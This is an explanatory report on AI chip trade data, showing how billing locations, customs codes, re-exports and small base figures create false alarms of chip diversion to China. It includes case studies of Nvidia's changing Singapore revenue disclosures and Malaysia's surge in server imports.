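# False alarms and innocent explanations in AI chip trade data

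## How AI servers are sold and shipped, and what each record counts

AI chips are processors for training and running artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia designs the best known ones. The chips reach data centers inside servers, which are rack-mounted computers that usually hold several chips along with memory and networking parts. Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to export the most capable AI chips to China. Journalists, researchers and legislators have since searched trade statistics and company accounts for signs of chips that reached China without one.

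Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country for which the export was not authorized. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that the total diverted through 2025 was about 660,000 H100-equivalents, meaning computing power expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. But lawful trade in AI servers also produces many odd figures. A false positive is a pattern with a legitimate cause that someone mistakes for diversion.

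The two are easy to confuse because no public record follows a server from factory to rack. The seller keeps an invoice, customs agencies in at least two countries keep declarations, and the data-center operator keeps a list of the machines it has installed. These records serve different purposes and often list different countries for the same server.

### What the export controls covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the U.S. Commerce Department, regulates exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the need for a license generally depends on the type of item, the country of destination, the end user and the end use. Published customs statistics show the rough type of item and the country, but not the end user or the end use, so a trade figure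 alone can rarely establish that a shipment broke the rules.

The October 2022 rule applied to chips above certain technical thresholds, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. BIS tightened it in October 2023. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists the A800 and H800, which the company had made for Chinese customers, among the newly affected products, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam among the affected countries. BIS also extended the license requirement to any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) reports that BIS added Malaysia and Singapore to the list of countries in November 2026, along with Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Before then, a company with no Chinese parent could generally receive Nvidia's best servers in Malaysia without a license.

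Nvidia also designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license too. According to Epoch AI, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by then. Large Chinese purchases of Nvidia hardware in 2024 and early 2025 may therefore have been entirely legal.

The export rules applied to the movement of chips, and no chip moves when a company in Shenzhen rents servers in Malaysia over a network. In April 2026 Epoch AI described such remote access as generally permitted, subject to end-use restrictions and screening against sanctions lists. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, had complained to Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to it. The House passed a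 bill on the subject in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but remote access remained generally permitted until the November rule. For most of the relevant period, therefore, a Chinese tenant in a Malaysian data center was not evidence of diversion, although a Chinese owner of the servers could be, because of the 2023 rule on headquarters.

### One order under four countries

Suppose an American cloud company wants $100 million of AI servers for a data center it runs in Johor, in southern Malaysia. It buys them directly from an American chip designer, and its purchasing office in Singapore pays the bill.

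The designer's engineers in California first design the chip, then send the design to Taiwan as data. Customs agencies record goods, so this step does not appear in merchandise trade statistics.

The chip is manufactured in Taiwan. Nvidia owns no chip factories and relies on foundries such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make its silicon wafers. It buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Packaging firms then join the processor and memory in a single unit, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron handle assembly and testing. Parts may cross several borders along the way. Memory from a South Korean factory, for instance, is imported into Taiwan, then exported as a small part of a Taiwanese server.

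When the servers are ready, the seller sends its invoice to Singapore, the billing location. The servers fly from Taiwan to Malaysia, the shipping destination. The shipper files an export declaration with Taiwan's customs agency and names Malaysia. The importer files a declaration in Malaysia and names Taiwan, because import statistics normally go by the country of origin, where the goods were made.

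When the seller later publishes its accounts, it could report the sale by billing location, which would count it as Singapore revenue. If it instead reports sales by the country where the customer has its headquarters, as Nvidia has since late 2025, the order counts as American revenue.

| Record | Who makes it | Country it carries | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Seller | Singapore | $100 million |
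| Company revenue, headquarters basis | Seller | United States | $100 million |
| Export declaration | Shipper, in Taiwan | Malaysia | $100 million |
| Import declaration | Importer, in Malaysia | Taiwan | $101 million |

All four entries are correct, and the extra million in the last row is freight and insurance. But an analyst who compared the invoice with Singapore's import statistics would find $100 million of servers missing, because the servers never went there. The installed inventory, which is the operator's list of machines in the Johor building, would explain the gap. An inspector can check it against the racks, but outsiders almost never see it.

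In many orders, the cloud company buys from a distributor or from a contract server maker, a company, often Taiwanese, that builds servers for cloud companies and server brands. The chip designer's direct customer is then that intermediary. Nvidia booked $42.3 billion of revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. It estimates that 76 percent of the data-center portion was for end customers in the United States and Europe. A single unnamed direct customer made up 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue that year, so one buyer's address can move about a fifth of all sales from one country's total to another's.

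Nvidia's revenue figure for China is also easy to misread. In the quarter to April 2026, the company reported $4.6 billion from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong, though it had not yet earned anything from its licenses to ship the H200, a more capable chip than the H20, to China. The figure covers all of Nvidia's products, including gaming cards, and the company warns that the end customer and shipping location may both differ from the headquarters location.

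### How customs agencies count

Importers and exporters give each shipment an HS code, a number from the Harmonized System that customs agencies use to classify goods. The first six digits are common to all countries, and a country may add more of its own. None of the common codes stands for "AI chip." Economists at the U.S. Federal Reserve Board, de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, track AI hardware through three codes that also take in ordinary computer equipment:

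- 8471.50, processing units, which includes complete servers such as Nvidia's DGX;
- 8471.80, other units of computers, which includes the HGX baseboards that carry the chips inside a server;
- 8473.30, parts and accessories, which includes graphics cards.

A narrower code does not necessarily help. The United States has a ten-digit code for graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia makes, but American imports under it are far lower than one would expect from TSMC's output. De Soyres and colleagues think this is probably because the processors arrive inside cards and servers, which have their own codes. They also found that Taiwan and the United States tend to record the same trade under different codes.

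The country entry on a customs form causes more trouble than the product entry. Under the international recommendations set out by UN Comtrade, the United Nations database of trade statistics, an importing country should record the country of origin, and an exporting country should record the last destination known when the goods leave. Ideally, the importing country should also record the country of consignment, from which the goods were dispatched to it. For goods flown directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, these rules produce matching entries.

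If the invented order instead passes through a distributor's warehouse in Singapore, and the Taiwanese exporter does not know who the final buyer is, Taiwan records $100 million of exports to Singapore. Singapore records an import from Taiwan and then an export to Malaysia. Malaysia, which records imports by country of origin, records an import from Taiwan. Malaysia's figures now include $100 million of servers from Taiwan that Taiwan never recorded as exports to Malaysia, and Singapore's include $100 million of exports that Malaysia never recorded as imports from Singapore. The same batch of servers adds $200 million to recorded world exports. If Malaysia also published the country of consignment, its data would list Singapore, which would explain the mismatches.

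The stop in Singapore is a re-export, which means that imported goods are sent on to another country, with or without further assembly. (Statisticians often use the word only for goods that leave without significant processing.) If the crates only change planes at Changi airport and never formally enter Singapore, they are in transit, and Singapore's trade statistics exclude them. The OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) puts identified re-exports at about $905 billion in 2024, or 4 percent of world goods exports. They make up roughly 90 percent of Hong Kong's exports. Only about 30 percent of countries report the value and destination of their re-exports, and about 20 percent also report the origin, so an analyst often has to infer the middle leg of a journey.

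Free zones are areas, often next to a port or airport, where goods can be stored or processed before they enter the domestic market. Countries that use what statisticians call the general trade system count goods as imports when they enter a free zone. Countries that use the strict version of the special trade system count them only once they are free of customs restrictions. A server in a free zone can therefore appear in the exporter's statistics but not the importer's, even though it is physically in the importing country.

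Exporters and importers also value the goods differently. Exporters report a value "free on board" (FOB), which covers the goods and the cost of getting them to the exporting country's border. Importers report "cost, insurance and freight" (CIF), which adds the cost of the onward journey. This accounts for the extra million in the table. The difference makes the import figure higher, but it should be small for AI servers because they are so expensive per kilogram. It cannot explain an import figure that is twice the export figure, or one that is lower than the export figure.

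Records can also differ because of timing. Countries should record goods when they cross the border, so a shipment that leaves Taiwan on December 31 and lands on January 1 counts as an export in one year and an import in the next. A company's fiscal year may also differ from the calendar year, as with Nvidia's last one, which ended on January 25. A gap caused only by timing should reverse in the next period, so timing is one of the easier explanations to test.

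### Mirror gaps and their innocent causes

Analysts who look for diversion often use mirror data, which are the exporter's and importer's records of the same trade. The difference between the two records is called the mirror gap. Large gaps were common long before anyone had a reason to smuggle AI chips, so a gap is not a reliable measure of what went missing. *Asymmetry Analysis of International Merchandise Trade Statistics for Malaysia*, by Wan Hasan, Ahmad Zuhkhori and two colleagues at Malaysia's statistics department, compares the country's 2010 figures with those of its trading partners. Malaysia recorded $25.1 billion of exports to China, while China recorded $50.4 billion of imports from Malaysia. Singapore recorded $42.0 billion of exports to Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $18.7 billion of imports from Singapore. Gaps for single product codes could be even larger. Under 8473.30,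 the code that now includes Nvidia's graphics cards, Malaysia's exports to Vietnam and Vietnam's imports from Malaysia differed by 167 percent, on a scale that seems to stop at 200. If so, one country's figure was about eleven times the other's.

Wan Hasan and colleagues emphasize re-exports, valuation, trade systems and timing as possible causes of such gaps, though the earlier research they cite also lists smuggling. In 2024, American and Mexican statistics on semiconductors going from the United States to Mexico differed by about $10.2 billion. The OECD traces this difference to chips made elsewhere that passed through the United States. American officials recorded them as exports to Mexico, while Mexican officials recorded them as imports from the country that made them.

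Five innocent causes of false alarms recur in AI chip trade data. Centralized billing records sales under a country where the customer pays for the goods but doesn't receive them. Real data-center demand can multiply a country's server imports within a year or two, especially if it had few servers before. Goods may also enter a country for assembly or storage and then be re-exported. Differing product codes can make trade appear to move from one category to another, and differences in timing can shift it between months or years. Several of these causes can affect the same shipment.

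They can also hide diversion. U.S. prosecutors alleged in August 2025 that the owners of ALX Solutions, a small California company, sent chips toward China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster, the export papers named such forwarders as the final recipients, so in the statistics the shipments would look like normal trade with two busy hubs. Prosecutors say another network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, relabeling them in American warehouses and declaring them as "adapters." Chips that leave under a false description never enter the server figures, so comparing server codes would not have found them.

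## Nvidia's Singapore revenue, billed in one country and shipped to others

Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion of its revenue to Singapore in fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025. That was 18 percent of its total revenue, and in some quarters the share reached 22 percent. Most of this revenue was listed under Singapore because Nvidia sorted revenue by billing location, and nearly all the goods on the Singapore invoices went elsewhere. Many people suspected that the chips were leaking to China, because Singapore has about six million people, limited land and power for data centers, and a very large trade with China. How much of that suspicion the billing explanation removes depends on the wording of a few footnotes, which Nvidia changed several times between 2024 and 2025.

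### How Singapore's share grew

In the quarter to October 2022, when the American export controls began, Nvidia billed $536 million to Singapore, about 9 percent of its revenue. The figure for the same quarter rose to $2.7 billion in 2023 (Nvidia, 2023) and $7.7 billion in 2024 (Nvidia, 2024).

| Quarter ending | Billed to Singapore | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $0.5 billion | 9% |
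| April 2023 | $0.8 billion | 11% |
| October 2023 | $2.7 billion | 15% |
| April 2024 | $4.0 billion | 16% |
| October 2024 | $7.7 billion | 22% |
| April 2025 | $9.0 billion | 20% |
| July 2025 | about $10 billion | 22% |

Part of the increase in Singapore billing came from the AI boom. Nvidia's total revenue grew almost sixfold between the October quarters of 2022 and 2024, so billing to Singapore would have reached about $3.2 billion even if its share had stayed at 9 percent. The other $4.5 billion came from the rise in Singapore's share. Three direct customers each accounted for 12 percent of Nvidia's revenue, or about $4.2 billion, in the later quarter. If one company of that size had moved its purchasing office to Singapore, that would explain most of the $4.5 billion without any new buyers or any change in where the chips went. Nvidia does not name these customers, so outsiders cannot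 check whether this happened.

Analysts' first explanations were reassuring but mistaken. In November 2023, after Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue had reached 15 percent, a CNBC article carried by NBC Washington quoted a Maybank Securities analyst who attributed the revenue to Singapore's many data centers and cloud providers. Analysts at Citi made a similar point. TechHQ's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue soars thanks to Singapore* quoted a more careful observer, Srikanth Chandrashekhar, who pointed out that chips are not necessarily used where they are billed. The data-center explanation and the later smuggling explanation both assume that the chips had gone to Singapore.

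### Why a company would pay from Singapore

A multinational that runs data centers in several countries can place all its orders through one purchasing company, like the Singapore office in the invented Johor order. That company negotiates prices for the whole group, pays the invoices and can then charge the subsidiary that will run the servers. Singapore is a common place for such offices because thousands of foreign companies already have regional headquarters there.

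Wccftech, a hardware news site, suggests that the usual reasons for billing in one country and shipping to another are tax, logistics and regulation, though it notes that Nvidia has not disclosed its specific reasons. The site also attributes the Singapore figure to accounting rules that tie revenue to the entity issuing the invoice. This misreads Nvidia's notes, which refer to the billing location of the customer, who receives the invoice. If an American subsidiary of Nvidia billed a customer's Singapore office, the sale would still count as Singapore revenue.

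### The questions in parliament

Singapore's parliament discussed the matter on February 18, 2025. Gao and Heijmans (2025) reported that day, in *Singapore buys only small amount of Nvidia chips, official says*, that American officials were investigating whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore. Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, gave the main answer in parliament, which the Ministry of Trade and Industry published as *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025). He said that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's overall revenue, and that major enterprises and the government used most of those products inside the country. He said the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore involved no physical shipment into the country.

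Jamus Lim, an opposition member and economist, was not satisfied. According to the ministry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025), he cited Nvidia's accounts for the nine months to October 2024, in which Singapore made up about 20 percent of the company's revenue. He thought legitimate accounting practices explained the figure and did not allege fraud, but he worried that such a conspicuous imbalance would still invite action against Singapore. He asked whether the foreign ministry considered transshipment good or bad for the national interest. He was right about Singapore's share but understated the dollar amount, saying that it was about $7 billion and that it exceeded China's $12 billion. Singapore's revenue was roughly $7 billion in the last quarter alone and $17.4 billion over the nine months.

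Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, replied that Singapore's trade is three times its gross domestic product, and that there was nothing unusual about a company booking 22 percent of its sales in Singapore while delivering 1 percent there. Tan then specified that both percentages referred to the quarter from August to October 2024. He said that global companies commonly centralize billing in their hubs, and that where a sale is billed has no bearing on where the goods go.

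Tan's figure means that less than $351 million of products arrived in Singapore in a quarter when Nvidia billed $7.7 billion there. According to Nvidia's annual report of February 2025, shipments to Singapore made up under 2 percent of revenue in fiscal 2025, or less than $2.6 billion, against $23.7 billion billed there. The two figures cover different periods and both are upper limits, so they do not conflict. Tan said his figure was based on the government's checks and the data it had on hand, which makes it at least partly independent of Nvidia's. He did not explain how the government had carried out the checks.

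However, both figures may leave out Nvidia chips that enter Singapore inside other companies' servers, so the total number entering could be larger than they suggest. If Nvidia ships processors to a factory in Taiwan, where another company builds them into servers and sells the servers to a buyer in Singapore, Nvidia records the processors as shipped to Taiwan. Tan spoke of products "sold by Nvidia," and it is unclear whether he would have counted those servers.

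The ministers also said that Singapore enforces export controls agreed on by groups of countries, such as those under the Wassenaar Arrangement, but has no legal obligation to enforce unilateral US controls. It expects companies to take the US controls into account, and promises to act against deception. When Balakrishnan said that nothing was unusual, he was therefore not claiming that every buyer had complied with US rules. Because of these limits in Singapore's law, the case its prosecutors brought soon afterwards over AI servers is a fraud case.

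### How Nvidia changed its footnotes

Nvidia stated in its November 2023 quarterly report that it based its geographic figures on billing location. It first included a note on shipping in its May 2024 quarterly report. Most shipments associated with Singapore revenue had gone to the United States or Taiwan that quarter, Nvidia wrote, and shipments to Singapore were insignificant.

This note was the most informative about routes because it named the destinations. By November 2024, Nvidia had replaced those names with "locations other than Singapore." Even the earlier wording did not identify the final destination, since a chip sent to Taiwan for assembly usually leaves again in a server.

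In its annual report of February 2025, Nvidia renamed its table of revenue by country "Geographic Revenue based upon Customer Billing Location," and a note put shipments to Singapore at under 2 percent of revenue. The new label described the method Nvidia had already been using. For the quarter to April 2024, the report Nvidia filed before the change and the one it filed a year later both give $4,037 million for Singapore, and the amounts for every other country also match. Some critics nevertheless took the new label as a change of method. In *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship*, a collection of posts, the pseudonymous blogger kakashiii111, who has followed these figures since 2023, accused Nvidia and its auditor of inventing their own definition to satisfy disclosure rules.

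Nvidia wrote in its May quarterly report to the American securities regulator, *Form 10-Q* (2025), that customers used Singapore to centralize invoicing while Nvidia's products were "almost always shipped elsewhere." It added that over 99 percent of the controlled data-center compute revenue billed to Singapore was for orders from US-based customers.

Six months later, the Singapore line disappeared. In its November *Form 10-Q* (2025), Nvidia switched to reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters and restated earlier periods to match. It explained that billing location had often reflected where a customer centralized its invoices, even though the products almost always went elsewhere. It believed headquarters location gave "a better representation of the geographic profile" of its revenue. Any customers with headquarters in Singapore now fall under "Other." In the most recent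 of these reports, from August, Nvidia (2026) specifies that it uses the headquarters of direct customers, the companies that buy from Nvidia itself.

### What the 99 percent covers

The 99 percent figure became Nvidia's strongest answer to suspicions about Singapore. It applies to "controlled Data Center compute," which Nvidia defines as products that meet either of two entries in the American export control list, 3A090.a and 4A090.a. Its examples include the A100, H100, H200, B200 and GB200, which are the chips that matter most for diversion. Even if all $9.0 billion billed to Singapore in the quarter to April 2025 had been for controlled compute, customers based outside the United States would have ordered less than about $90 million of it.

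The H20, Nvidia's chip for China, is not on the list. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the same quarter, before the government began to require a license on April 9. A Chinese company could have paid for any number of them through a Singapore office without changing the 99 percent figure. Gaming cards and networking equipment also fall outside the definition. Nvidia gave no dollar amount for the controlled compute, so outsiders can't tell whether it was most of the $9.0 billion or half.

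Many of Nvidia's direct customers are intermediaries, so "US-based customers" are not necessarily the final buyers. An order from an American server maker would presumably count toward the 99 percent, whoever later bought the servers. A buyer such as Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials have investigated, does not appear in the figure if it gets its machines from another firm. The statement also does not cover where Nvidia shipped the goods, anything billed to other countries, or fiscal 2025, when billing to Singapore grew fastest.

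Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, gave a broader version in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that August. She said that over 99 percent of data-center compute revenue billed to Singapore was for US-based customers, leaving out the word "controlled." The omission may have made little difference that quarter, because Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China, though it did sell about $650 million of them to a customer elsewhere. Her version would be wrong, however, if applied to the previous quarter.

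In May 2025 the blogger kakashiii111 added the $9 billion billed to Singapore to the roughly $21 billion billed to the United States, concluded that American customers should account for 68 percent of revenue, and asked why Nvidia had reported 53 percent. But Nvidia's 53 percent was the share billed outside the United States, and the share billed to the United States was 47 percent. The 68 percent also assumes that the 99 percent figure applied to everything billed to Singapore.

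The true American share was 58 percent, according to Nvidia (2026), which restated that quarter's revenue a year later by the location of customers' headquarters. American revenue was $4.9 billion higher than in the billing figures, a difference equal to a little over half of what Nvidia had billed to Singapore. Revenue from customers with headquarters in China was also higher, at $9.7 billion compared with $5.5 billion in the billing figures.

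That means Chinese companies were billed at least $4.1 billion outside China. At most $1.6 billion of this could have been in the "Other" category, so at least $2.5 billion must have been billed in Singapore, Taiwan or the United States. In June 2025, kakashiii111 had guessed that Chinese companies had bought at least $1 billion of H20s through Singapore subsidiaries, because billing there had risen by $3 billion in one quarter, twice the usual increase. That jump is weak evidence by itself. The restated figures make the guess fairly plausible, although they don't identify the product or the billing country. If the guess is right, the purchases were probably legal, since the H20 needed no license for most of the quarter.

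### Checking the billing figures against the headquarters figures

For fiscal 2025 as a whole, customers billed in the United States accounted for about 47 percent of Nvidia's revenue, or roughly $61 billion. In Nvidia's restated annual figures (2026), which classify revenue by customer headquarters, the American total was $77.5 billion, or 59 percent. The change of method moved a net amount of about $16 billion to the United States. If all the revenue billed to Singapore had come from American companies, and nothing else had moved, the shift would have been $23.7 billion and the American share about 65 percent.

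The direction fits Nvidia's explanation, since a large amount of revenue did turn out to belong to American companies that were billed abroad. But about $7.5 billion is left over, and several kinds of offsetting moves could account for it. For example, all of the Singapore revenue may have gone to the American line, while $7.5 billion billed in the United States moved out of it because the buyers had foreign headquarters. The total would be the same if only $12 billion of the Singapore revenue was American and another $4 billion came from American companies with billing offices in other countries. The remaining $11.7 billion from Singapore would then have belonged to Chinese, Taiwanese and other customers.

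Nvidia's quarterly reports also give the other countries' figures for the first nine months of that year. The table compares the original billing figures with the restated ones, in billions of dollars, and adds the quarter to April 2025.

| | Nine months to Oct. 2024: billing | Headquarters | Change | Quarter to Apr. 2025: billing | Headquarters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.3 | 53.9 | +12.6 | 20.7 | 25.7 | +4.9 |
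| Taiwan | 15.3 | 17.4 | +2.1 | 7.2 | 7.6 | +0.5 |
| China and Hong Kong | 11.6 | 17.2 | +5.7 | 5.5 | 9.7 | +4.1 |
| Singapore | 17.4 | in Other | −17.4 | 9.0 | in Other | −9.0 |
| Other | 5.7 | 2.7 | −3.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 | −0.6 |

The simplest assumption is that, over the nine months, revenue moved only from the two lines that shrank to the three that grew. In that case, at most $3.0 billion of the American gain came from "Other", and between $9.6 billion and $12.6 billion came from Singapore. That is 55 to 72 percent of what Nvidia had billed in Singapore, and most of the remaining Singapore revenue belonged to Chinese and Taiwanese companies.

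The real flows were surely messier. When sales are counted by headquarters instead of billing location, an American company's purchases through a Taipei office move from Taiwan's total to the American one, while a Taiwanese company's purchases through a California office move the other way. The published totals show only the net difference. Separating these flows would require a table that classifies each sale by both billing location and headquarters, but Nvidia has published only the totals for each. Even that table would not show where the products were shipped. A server that an American company bought through Singapore could have gone to Texas, Johor or Shenzhen without changing any figure in this comparison.

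Customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for only $4.4 billion of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025, and that includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states as well as Singapore. Small front companies in Singapore therefore cannot have bought $23.7 billion of chips directly from Nvidia, unless Nvidia recorded their headquarters wrongly. They could have bought chips from the server makers and distributors that Nvidia supplies.

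### What the headquarters basis hides

When Nvidia dropped the Singapore line in November 2025, the blogger kakashiii111 called the new method an accounting trick that made "inconvenient export flows disappear without touching a single supply chain." The blogger pointed out that Nvidia had changed its presentation twice in less than a year, both times while Singapore was attracting unwelcome attention. In an earlier post, the blogger had complained that investors could not tell which countries Nvidia's products were going to, or how exposed the company therefore was to wars and new regulations.

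The complaint about destinations is fair, but it also applies to the old method, which recorded where customers were billed and not where chips were shipped. That is why the Singapore figure misled people for two years. The headquarters table has no Singapore line for Nvidia to explain, so outsiders have lost a conspicuous number that prompted questions and the footnotes Nvidia wrote to answer them. Nvidia evidently keeps some record of destinations, because it calculated the share that went to Singapore. It could have published revenue by shipping destination beside the new table but chose not to.

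The new method, however, shows more about Chinese ownership. An invoice to a Chinese company's Singapore office now counts as Chinese revenue instead of Singapore revenue. For the nine months to October 2024, the new method raised China's reported share of Nvidia's revenue from 13 percent to 19 percent. A company trying to conceal its sales to Chinese customers would be unlikely to choose a method that added $5.7 billion to the reported figure. Headquarters also matter legally, because of the 2023 rule on buyers with Chinese parent companies.

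Nvidia's reason for the change is therefore sound, but only up to a point. A customer's headquarters is a better guide than the invoice to who ultimately pays for the chips, at least when the direct customer also uses them. It is a poor guide when the customer builds servers for someone else, as Taiwanese companies do for American cloud companies. Between the quarters ending in April and July 2026, revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers jumped from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion, while revenue from American customers fell slightly. A careless reader could mistake that for a surge in demand in Taiwan, much as earlier readers misread the Singapore figures.

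### What the billing explanation rules out

If Nvidia's shipping figures are even roughly right, Singapore never received a fifth of the company's output, and there are no missing chips to explain. The inference that chips had gone to China assumed that those billed to Singapore were also shipped there, in numbers its data centers could not have absorbed. Tan's figure, which comes from the government, supports Nvidia's account. Nvidia also made its claims in filings to a securities regulator, where false statements carry legal risk, though the quarterly reports, including the one with the 99 percent figure, are unaudited.

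Diversion by other routes remains possible. Two percent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $2.6 billion, which would buy about 87,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Nothing suggests that a large part of these were diverted, and Tan said that most of the products delivered to Singapore stayed in use there. But even a share that Nvidia once described as insignificant could include a serious smuggling operation.

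More important, almost all of the goods billed to Singapore went to other countries, and the billing explanation doesn't show what happened to them there. kakashiii111 noted in August 2025 that shipments of more than $8 billion of processors to Southeast Asia were roughly comparable to Nvidia's quarterly billing in Singapore. The two totals may not cover the same chips, and American cloud companies have data centers in the region. Still, if some of the Singapore invoices were for servers in Malaysia, an investigator could not tell from the buyer's American headquarters whether the servers were still there, and would have to look at the countries that received them.

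## Malaysia's server imports and how much a data-center boom explains

Taiwan exported about $3.4 million of computers to Malaysia in March 2023 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than 500 times as much. These figures come from export declarations, which name the last destination the shipper knew, whereas Nvidia's Singapore figures recorded only where customers paid. The machines therefore probably did go to Malaysia. Developers were also building large data centers there, mostly in Johor, and by a rough estimate, these had room, or soon would have, for the servers that arrived in early 2025. That estimate is too rough to show whether smugglers sent a tenth of the chips on to China.

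### What Taiwan recorded

The best known monthly figures come from Taiwan's International Trade Administration. Lennart Heim, an AI computing researcher, drew attention to them in April 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported them as exports of "computer systems." A month later the blogger kakashiii111 posted somewhat larger totals, which Nenni copied to a semiconductor forum in *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record*.

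| Month | Computer systems, from Tom's Hardware | Total in kakashiii111's post |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | $3.4 million | about $56 million (implied) |
| March 2024 | $402 million | not given |
| January 2025 | not given | $1.12 billion |
| February 2025 | not given | $627 million |
| March 2025 | $1.87 billion | $1.96 billion |
| April 2025 | not given | $2.74 billion |

The post does not list its product codes, but it probably counts computer parts as well as computers. Tom's Hardware reported $61 million of parts for March 2025, which brings its total for the two to $1.93 billion, about $25 million less than the post's figure. The post's claim of a 3,400 percent rise implies exports of about $56 million in March 2023. Tom's Hardware's figures for computers and parts total $30 million for that month, again about $25 million less. So the post seems to include another category in which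 trade hardly changed.

TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) puts exports of computer systems in March 2025 at $2.40 billion, compared with $161 million a year earlier. The $2.40 billion fits neither column and is probably the April figure mislabeled as March. The article appeared on May 12, when the April data were new, and $2.40 billion is a plausible part of the post's $2.74 billion. If so, exports of computers grew fifteenfold in the year to April 2025 but less than fivefold in the year to March, mostly because April 2024 was weak.

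The post and several headlines called all of this "GPUs," or graphics processors. But Tom's Hardware describes its data as covering all of heading 8471, which runs from cheap laptops and tablets to storage servers and Nvidia's DGX machines. Heim's post, which the same article quotes, refers to the narrower code 8471.80, which includes the boards that carry Nvidia's chips. If the figures are for that code, they contain no laptops and the AI share is higher. The starting point of $3.4 million suggests they are, since that is very little for all the computers Taiwan sold to Malaysia in a month. In that case, the steady $25 million in the post's totals could be ordinary computers.

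### How a small base produced huge percentages

A base effect is a very large percentage rise caused by a very small starting figure. At an assumed $300,000 for a server with eight AI chips, the $3.4 million reported for March 2023 would buy 11 servers. Another order of that size that month would have cut the reported growth to March 2025 from about 55,000 percent to about 27,500 percent, while hardly changing the dollar increase.

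Annual totals are a steadier base for comparison than single months. According to kakashiii111's post, Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in these categories were $817 million in 2022, $1.28 billion in 2023 and $4.88 billion in 2024. April 2025 was 40 times the monthly average for 2022, 26 times that for 2023 and about 7 times that for 2024. The Tom's Hardware headline *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* later spread widely, but its figure measures growth from spring 2023 to spring 2025, not growth within 2025. A fairer summary is that exports almost quadrupled in 2024, and the monthly average for the first four months of 2025 was four times the 2024 average. That is still a remarkable rise, but a few large data centers could account for it.

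The post also compared the $5.33 billion of exports from February to April with the $43 billion of revenue that Nvidia had projected for that quarter, and concluded that Malaysia accounted for about 13 percent of that revenue. This overstates the shipments' share, because Taiwan's export figure is the price of finished machines, including other companies' memory and processors and the assembler's margin. Nvidia's revenue includes only what Nvidia charges for its own products.

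Malaysia's statistics support the view that the goods arrived. For April 2025, Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics* put imports of capital goods, meaning machinery and equipment, at 23.6 billion ringgit, 114 percent more than a year earlier. The increase was 12.6 billion ringgit, or roughly $2.9 billion at the time, close to Taiwan's $2.74 billion. Capital goods include much besides servers, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but both countries' data show a surge of about this size.

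More recent trade totals are higher still, though they cover all goods. The Department of Statistics Malaysia's export and trade balance figures for April 2026 imply imports of 153.9 billion ringgit, about 20 percent more than a year earlier. Taiwan's total exports reached a record $82.4 billion in August 2026, up 41 percent in a year. BusinessToday's *Taiwan's Surging Exports Spillover To Malaysia's E&E Sector* (2026) attributes this mainly to demand for AI hardware and semiconductors. Worldwide trade in servers has therefore kept growing, and a further rise in Malaysia's share would not be suspicious by itself.

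### The data centers in Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because they were straining its land, water and electricity. Johor, just across the strait, offered cheaper land and power. It received about $35 billion of investment as a result, according to *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (Chai, 2026) describes the state as having gone from negligible capacity to one of the world's largest new AI clusters.

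Approved data-center investment in Malaysia grew as abruptly as server imports. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that Malaysia approved 1.25 billion ringgit in 2021 and 95.8 billion ringgit in the first half of 2026 alone, 77 times as much. Despite this steep growth, the existence of the data centers is not in doubt. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom*, notes that their effect now shows in the country's economic growth. It counts 187 operating and planned data centers, 76 of them in Johor.

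Operators measure a data center's size by the electric power it can supply, in megawatts (MW). Published figures for Malaysia differ in what they include.

| Date | Area | Megawatts | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Johor | about 875 | Current capacity |
| November 2026 | Malaysia | about 1,400 | Current capacity |
| July 2026 | Johor | 7,000 | Current, under construction and planned |
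| 2031 | Johor | about 3,400 | Forecast average power use |

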